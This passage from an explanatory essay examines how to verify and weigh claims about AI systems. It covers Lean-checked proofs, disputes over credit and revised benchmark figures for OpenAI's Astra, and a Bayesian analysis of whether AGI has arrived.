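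The release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge wrote the statements about these functions rather than taking them from Mathlib. In two of them, writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" would have included actual zeros that are not on the line. Somebody has to read such details, but all the statements together total just over twenty lines, compared with 17 million lines of proof.

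The doubt about the Navier–Stokes result was whether the official problem allows an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* said everything else depended on this question, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of weakness. But the official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would resolve the problem. The two that OpenAI says it proved both allow a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta that he was thrilled the problem was solved. Mathematicians can still ask whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, as OpenAI's agents found for the Euler equations.

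Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. GPT-5's Erdős solutions could all have passed, because nothing was wrong with the mathematics.

It also can't settle who deserves the credit. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to outside forces after hearing of his and Alpöge's work. He says he got no answer when he asked whether its model had trained on their sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where they had put all their drafts. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's. Howlett notes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Euler proof uses a quite different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar one. OpenAI says that nobody there saw their work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.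 Outsiders can't resolve this because they can't examine the training data.

A similar method is weak evidence of copying, since both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular force. They built the solution from an infinite series of layers, each well-behaved on its own. The missing step was to make the combined force smooth.

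The proof doesn't record how much people helped, which matters greatly for a claim about AI. OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem, gave separate groups of agents the versions to prove or disprove, and moved agents over from other problems once the Euler result looked promising. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. This was more direction than mathematics, but it was much more help than a single prompt. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, OpenAI says that nearly all of the October papers came from one prompt to one agent.

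A person may also learn nothing from reading a verified proof. Lean accepted the first proof that Alpöge's AI produced, but Buckmaster called it "the most horrendous I have ever read", and Scientific American reports that its English explanation was barely readable.

### The figures OpenAI revised after Astra's launch

Nobody can check a benchmark score in Lean, so readers depend much more on the company that reports it. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. TNW gives the details of three:

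| Figure | First version | Changed to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI was considering a return to 5.5% |

The embargoed draft had also given reporters a different ARC-AGI-3 score from the one in the published post, 98.6% instead of more than 99%.

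TNW sees a pattern that mostly favours Astra, but the evidence is mixed. The changes to the hallucination rate and to Fable's score made Astra look better, until OpenAI reversed one completely and the other in part. But raising Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% made Astra's improvement look smaller, since Astra's 39% on the same test went from seven times Sol's score to 3.4 times. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run.

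Readers can't judge that explanation without more information. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford found that OpenAI's documentation for the hallucination test didn't give the number of questions. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so a drop to 2% could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the same drop would be unlikely to be chance. Reuel and Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent account, in which companies are still changing the settings and the grading in the last hours before a launch. The changes in the table are compatible with both accounts. Either way, anyone who quoted a figure from the post before it was changed now has a number that OpenAI no longer uses, and readers need the archived copies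 to see why.

### What early claims cost, and the case for speed

Announcing results early leaves other people to check them. If a specialist needed ten hours for each of the roughly 400 October papers without Lean code, checking them all would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on each result. Unless checking also takes less work, unverified results can accumulate faster than anyone can read them.

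Announcing results before they are verified can also damage trust that later research depends on. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If researchers decide they can't, they lose useful tools, and the companies lose expert users. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration within days, warning that competition between AI companies could harm the field. In June, the International Mathematical Union had already endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which raised concerns about the reliability of automatically generated results and about who gets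 credit for them.

There are still good arguments for announcing results quickly. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a verified proof and took their time over the explanation, as critics of hasty announcements recommend, and another team overtook them on the larger problem. Waiting also keeps useful results from other people. OpenAI argues that people ought to know how fast AI is advancing and what the next models may be able to do. Governments and rivals do need to hear early if a system can suddenly do far more than the last one. This supports announcing a capability quickly, though a warning is more useful with evidence.

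The best argument for announcing early is that publication brings in more checkers than any company employs. The Erdős claim lasted only days, OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers after one day, and the Riemann proof might have spent years with referees. Open scrutiny worked in these cases because outsiders had the material and someone cared enough to check it. It was slower for cold fusion because laboratories had to build their own apparatus with few instructions. It works worst for claims about unreleased models, where outsiders may have nothing to examine.

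### Possible remedies

Private review before an announcement catches mistakes while they are still easy to fix. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how OpenAI first sent the proof to outside mathematicians, who wrote a companion paper. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification*, one of them was Bloom, who had corrected the Erdős claim seven months earlier. A press embargo is less useful for this because it gives reporters time to write, but they can't find the errors unless they can show the material to experts. Any agreement to wait is also fragile when rivals are close, as the one between the two Utah universities was.

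A team that fears losing priority can protect it without publishing, by posting a dated hash of its proof. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same file but that reveals nothing about the contents. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have posted one on 22 August and then taken as long as they liked over the write-up. This would have proved that they had the Euler result by that date, though it would not have kept OpenAI from solving Navier–Stokes.

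Registering a plan in advance addresses a different problem, unreported attempts. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9%. It gave no such figures for ten proofs it had released in August, when Willison (2026) complained that it had not said how many problems it failed to solve at the same price. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, experts chose ten research problems beforehand, so everyone knew the total. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct and that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. The conditions still weren't fixed. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people chose the best of several attempts on some problems and that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Registering a plan works for benchmarks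 and contests, but not for discoveries a team makes by accident.

The most useful rule is to release the evidence with the claim. For mathematics, that means the Lean files and a short list of the statements to read. For its August proofs, OpenAI named twelve main results and gave the file and axioms for each, so a reader had twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. An independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study wants AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, which would help show how much people contributed. The group also wants them to stop trying hard problems on private models, to avoid a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. That would make results easier to reproduce but delay news of what the strongest models can do.

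When a computer cannot verify a study's findings, the evidence for them is the data. Retraction Watch describes a survey about AI and confidence at work that the American Psychological Association had promoted in a press release. The journal that published the survey retracted it because the author refused to share the data with the editors. If the journal had asked for the data before publication, the press release might never have been issued.

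Corrections should be as easy to find as the original claim. OpenAI handled this well in October, when it kept every earlier version of its papers public, put notices on the withdrawn ones and listed the changes in a history file. For Astra's scores in September, readers had to compare archived copies to find what had changed. Chen suggests that companies should always state what changed when they revise a published figure. This takes almost no effort and lets readers tell a corrected typo from a new run with better settings.

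Organisations that count results can also wait before updating the total. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before considering it for a Millennium Prize. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a quicker process for its collection of unsolved problems. When an automatic verifier accepts an AI system's solution, Epoch notes this on that problem's page, but it raises the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

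## Weighing the evidence for a claim

Verification can show that a system got the result its developers announced. Readers still have to decide how much the result should change their minds about whether the system is generally intelligent, particularly when other results suggest the opposite. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a method for deciding this.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

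The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2, for example, gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When new evidence E comes in, the rule for updating the odds is

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

Here G means the system is general and N means it is narrow. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the system is general divided by its probability if the system is narrow. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

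Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a new system is general. The system then passes a test that general systems pass 90% of the time and narrow ones 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds that the system is general rise from 0.25 to 0.75. The probability rises to about 0.43, so the system is still more likely to be narrow.

If an independent tester runs the test on hidden tasks, developers can't train on the tasks or pick favourable settings, and perhaps only 5% of narrow systems pass. If 90% of general systems pass, the likelihood ratio is 18. A pass then raises the odds that a system is general from 0.25 to 4.5, and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.82.

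The answer also depends on the starting probability:

| Probability before the test | After a pass, if 30% of narrow systems pass | After a pass, if 5% of narrow systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Two people can agree completely about a test and still disagree about the system that passed it. Sarma and colleagues describe similar disagreement among AI forecasters. It is partly explained by different definitions of AGI, but people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

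All of these numbers are guesses. The 90% can't be measured, because nobody has a collection of machines known to be general. The pass rate of narrow systems is easier to estimate, because researchers can build and test them, as they did with the small networks that solve ARC puzzles. The probabilities also depend on how "general" is defined, for example as doing most paid work or as learning as efficiently as a person.

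### Tests that share a weakness

Companies usually report many scores at once. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these scores together is correct only if the tests are independent both among general systems and among narrow ones.

Suppose the system in the example passes a mathematics test and a programming test, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent in this sense, the combined ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 0.69. But a developer that trains a model heavily on problems with automatically checkable answers will probably improve it at both. If 80% of narrow systems that pass the mathematics test also pass the programming test, compared with 95% of general ones, the programming result has a ratio of only about 1.2. The probability after both passes is then 0.47, barely more than after one.

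The error from treating related tests as independent grows with the number of tests. Five passes with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the probability of a claim from 0.20 to 0.98 if the tests were independent, but only to 0.43 if they all measured the same thing.

Krakauer's finding that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks is a reason to suspect this kind of overlap, though it doesn't show how large the discount should be. The overlap that misleads people is among narrow systems, but scores would also rise and fall together if general systems passed every test and narrow ones failed every test. In that case, a single test would be very informative.

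The same caution applies to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the signal but add that all the methods have significant limitations. People who trade in prediction markets may have read the surveys, so the methods are probably not fully independent.

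A new test usually provides more evidence if its weaknesses differ from those of earlier tests. If a model has already done well at mathematics and programming, a fair trial in an unfamiliar kitchen would add more evidence than a third set of problems with checkable answers.

### Results chosen from many

A company that reports only its best results gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each of which general systems pass 90% of the time and narrow ones 30%, and announces only three passes. A reader who assumes these were the only tests multiplies the three likelihood ratios, 3 × 3 × 3, to get 27, and raises the probability that the system is general from 0.2 to 0.87.

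But a narrow system has a 62% chance of passing at least three of the ten tests, and a general system is almost certain to. If the company would have announced its three best results whichever tests the system passed, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.62, or about 1.6, and the probability that the system is general rises only to 0.29. If the company published all ten results and the system had failed the other seven tests, it is almost certainly narrow, because a general system would pass about nine.

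OpenAI opened its launch post for Astra with three scores of 98% or more. It also published much lower scores, which the AGI Society lists as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Scores like these can still be records on difficult tests. Because OpenAI published them, readers can correct for the emphasis on the highest ones.

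A missing result is harder to correct for. In an October article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work tasks. The omission matters because GDPval is one of the most direct tests of the charter's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. It doesn't mean that Astra did badly, since a company may drop a benchmark for many reasons.

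Outside testers do not choose results to suit the company, but their findings on Astra were mixed. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d'OpenAI* (2026) reported the day after the launch that two evaluation firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, had seen no major advance overall, although Astra was strong at programming and hallucinated much less. ARC Prize, however, saw "a noticeable step-function change". The testers used different tasks, so both findings may be right.

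In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That is a reason to discount some scores, but prompt optimisation can hardly explain Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which gives a model almost no instructions.

Readers can weigh statements in the same way, by asking how likely the speaker would be to make them if they were false. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. Because he sells the chips and has made the claim before, he might well have said it about Astra whether or not it was general, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Critics have interests too, so their data and arguments are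 better evidence than their verdicts. Marcus has a bet to win, and ARC Prize would have less reason to build new tests if AGI had arrived.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared what was publicly known about Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test. Its list of tests includes proposals from a survey presented at a 2020 AGI conference, as well as newer benchmarks.

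The evidence for Astra differs greatly from test to test. This table covers some of the proposals:

| Test | What it asks of a system | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | ARC Prize tested Astra itself |
| Time horizon | Complete long tasks alone | METR published an estimate in November |
| Imitation game (Turing) | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
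| Lovelace test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people do for pay | Partial, from benchmarks of office and computer work |
| Coffee test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Would need a robot; Astra is software |

The AGI Society found no direct evaluation of Astra for many of the other dimensions that researchers have proposed. Most of the evidence comes from tasks a model can do on a computer, including mathematics, science, programming and browsing. This range of tasks is wider than any earlier AI system could handle, but the results are likely to overlap. The physical and social tests would provide more independent evidence. Columbia Engineering illustrates Nilsson's test with the jobs of accountant, construction worker and marriage counsellor. Benchmarks that use office software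 are relevant to the accountant's job but hardly to the other two.

A test that nobody has run on Astra leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so someone who started with a low probability can reasonably keep it. But a long list of such tests is not evidence that Astra would fail them.

### Evidence from a different system

The AGI Society marks the imitation game and the Lovelace test as "Prior GPT evidence". Results from an older model are some evidence about a newer one in the same family, which will often be at least as good. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 convinced people in a Turing test that it was human, and it would be surprising if Astra couldn't. But developers change a model's training between versions and may improve programming at the expense of conversation, so only a new test would show whether Astra can.

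Evidence transfers much less well from a stronger model to a weaker one. An internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The internal model would probably have found the proof whether or not Astra was general, so the discovery has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that Astra is AGI. The discovery is good evidence about what OpenAI can build, but Huang's claim was about Astra. Astra's own work in Lean does count as evidence of considerable skill in formal mathematics.

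Combining the best results of several systems can make it look as if one general system exists when none does. Suppose a company has one model that proves theorems, another that controls a robot and a third that writes good novels. No single model can do all three, even though the company can. If the company connected the models so that they could handle a new task together, the combination would be a single system that testers could evaluate. The same applies to results from different harnesses, prompts or versions of one model.

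### Positions on whether AGI has arrived

People disagree about AGI partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they want different things from the definition. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that the most important parts of AGI had already been achieved and predicted that people would recognise this decades later. It also acknowledged that the models of the time invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

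Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that language models learn only to predict the next word, but that doing this well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser noted that this isn't true of people, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replied that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

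On this view, Astra's test scores hardly matter, because AGI arrived years before Astra. The argument is stronger on breadth than on ability, because a user can ask a model for almost anything but the model may do it badly. Someone who accepts the argument could still place the models of 2023 at the lowest level of AGI in Morris and colleagues' grid, below a skilled adult.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, answered the essay by recalling earlier failed predictions, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That record is a good reason to give new claims a low initial probability, but it isn't evidence about any particular model.

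The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, also think that current AI qualifies. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They instead ask whether a model is more like a person, who clearly has general intelligence, or a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't. If they are right, dividing systems into "general" and "narrow" is too crude, and readers would do better to spread their probability over several levels of generality.

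Brockman thinks AGI has probably arrived, mainly because Astra can operate almost any software a person can. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler. In the Stratechery interview, as Bu Shuqing summarised it for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, he said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is partly a prediction about public opinion, which a survey could check. Huang went further than Brockman but gave no reasons in his post.

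ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are much simpler than the real world, and is considering how later tests might measure open-ended innovation and a system's ability to improve itself.

ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played. Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a different harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This adds useful evidence to the score, because a system that had merely memorised solutions would not need to build and correct a model of the game.

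Goertzel and Bach think that important abilities are still missing. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The remark about speed is weak evidence against human-level AGI, since a machine that could do everything a leading researcher can would easily qualify. The creativity objection is more serious but harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as creative.

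Bach objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet or use enormous computing power to answer the simplest question. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 answers only part of this objection. Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful player to learn each game, but only after training on far more data than any person could read. Whether that training should count against it depends on how intelligence is defined, so further test scores won't settle the question.

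### The complaint about moving goalposts

Many people complain that critics of AI raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Béchard made this complaint in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in November 2025, and warned that "the intelligence that arrives may be one we hardly recognize". Semafor summarises some of his examples: an observer from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, yet when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, it "barely made the news".

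The usual reply is that a machine's success on a test can show that the test was poor. In 2003 a program of about 960 lines scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. People had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to do this, and the program showed that it didn't. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had underestimated the probability that a narrow system would pass. Correcting that estimate is ordinary learning from evidence, and it would be a mistake to keep using the test as before.

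Critics' objection to a test is convincing when they can point to a narrow system that passes it or a shortcut that works, but much weaker when their only reason is that a machine has passed.

Critics can also treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence without contradicting themselves. Suppose that 99% of general systems can follow a simple set of written instructions, and so can 70% of narrow ones. If the probability that a system is general starts at 0.2, a failure lowers it to less than 0.01, while a pass raises it only to 0.26. ARC Prize took a similar position. It regarded low scores on its games as a sign that AI lacked something people have, but it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It said this before Astra scored 99.9%, so it did not change its standard in response to that score.

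Marcus's case is less clear. He answered Huang's post within hours, objecting that it offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues but then turned to the ten tasks of his bet with Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks look more like superintelligence, which is a fair criticism of those that call for prize-winning work. But the bet dates from the end of 2024 and the definition from October 2025, so Marcus returned to an older standard rather than inventing a harder one after seeing Astra.

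People who announce AGI can also move the goalposts, by lowering the standard. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this charge against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the distinction.

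### How criteria fixed in advance help, and where they fail

Critics and enthusiasts both find it harder to change a standard if they published it before the result. Marcus and Brundage published ten tasks in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues published a score on which 100% means AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, government planners should revise any scenario that assumes AGI is far away.

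Setting criteria in advance doesn't help much if there are several to choose from. Someone who has endorsed both an easy standard and a hard one can wait for the result and then cite whichever suits them. Marcus did nothing dishonest by returning to his bet, but he would have been easier to hold to account if he had said in 2025 which standard took priority. Similarly, a company with three definitions of AGI can claim success by citing whichever one its system meets.

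Publishing a criterion also lets developers prepare for it. Suppose 90% of general systems would pass a test. If 5% of narrow systems would pass without preparation, and 30% after their developers had spent a year on similar tasks, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 18 to 3. Testers can limit this effect by publishing the rules and keeping the tasks secret. They can do little about a criterion that was badly chosen from the start, such as the 1971 speech target, which didn't specify how difficult the grammar had to be. Keeping such a criterion is fair to developers who met it, but doesn't make their result better evidence of general intelligence.

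Saying what will not count as proof is also not enough. ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but it didn't say how much it should raise anyone's confidence. Critics and enthusiasts could fill this gap by writing down, before a test, how likely they think a general system is to pass and how likely a narrow one is. Suppose a critic gives narrow systems a 5% chance of passing, and a system then passes. The critic can still doubt that the system is general, but only if they thought this was unlikely before the test or have since learned something about the test or how the system passed it.
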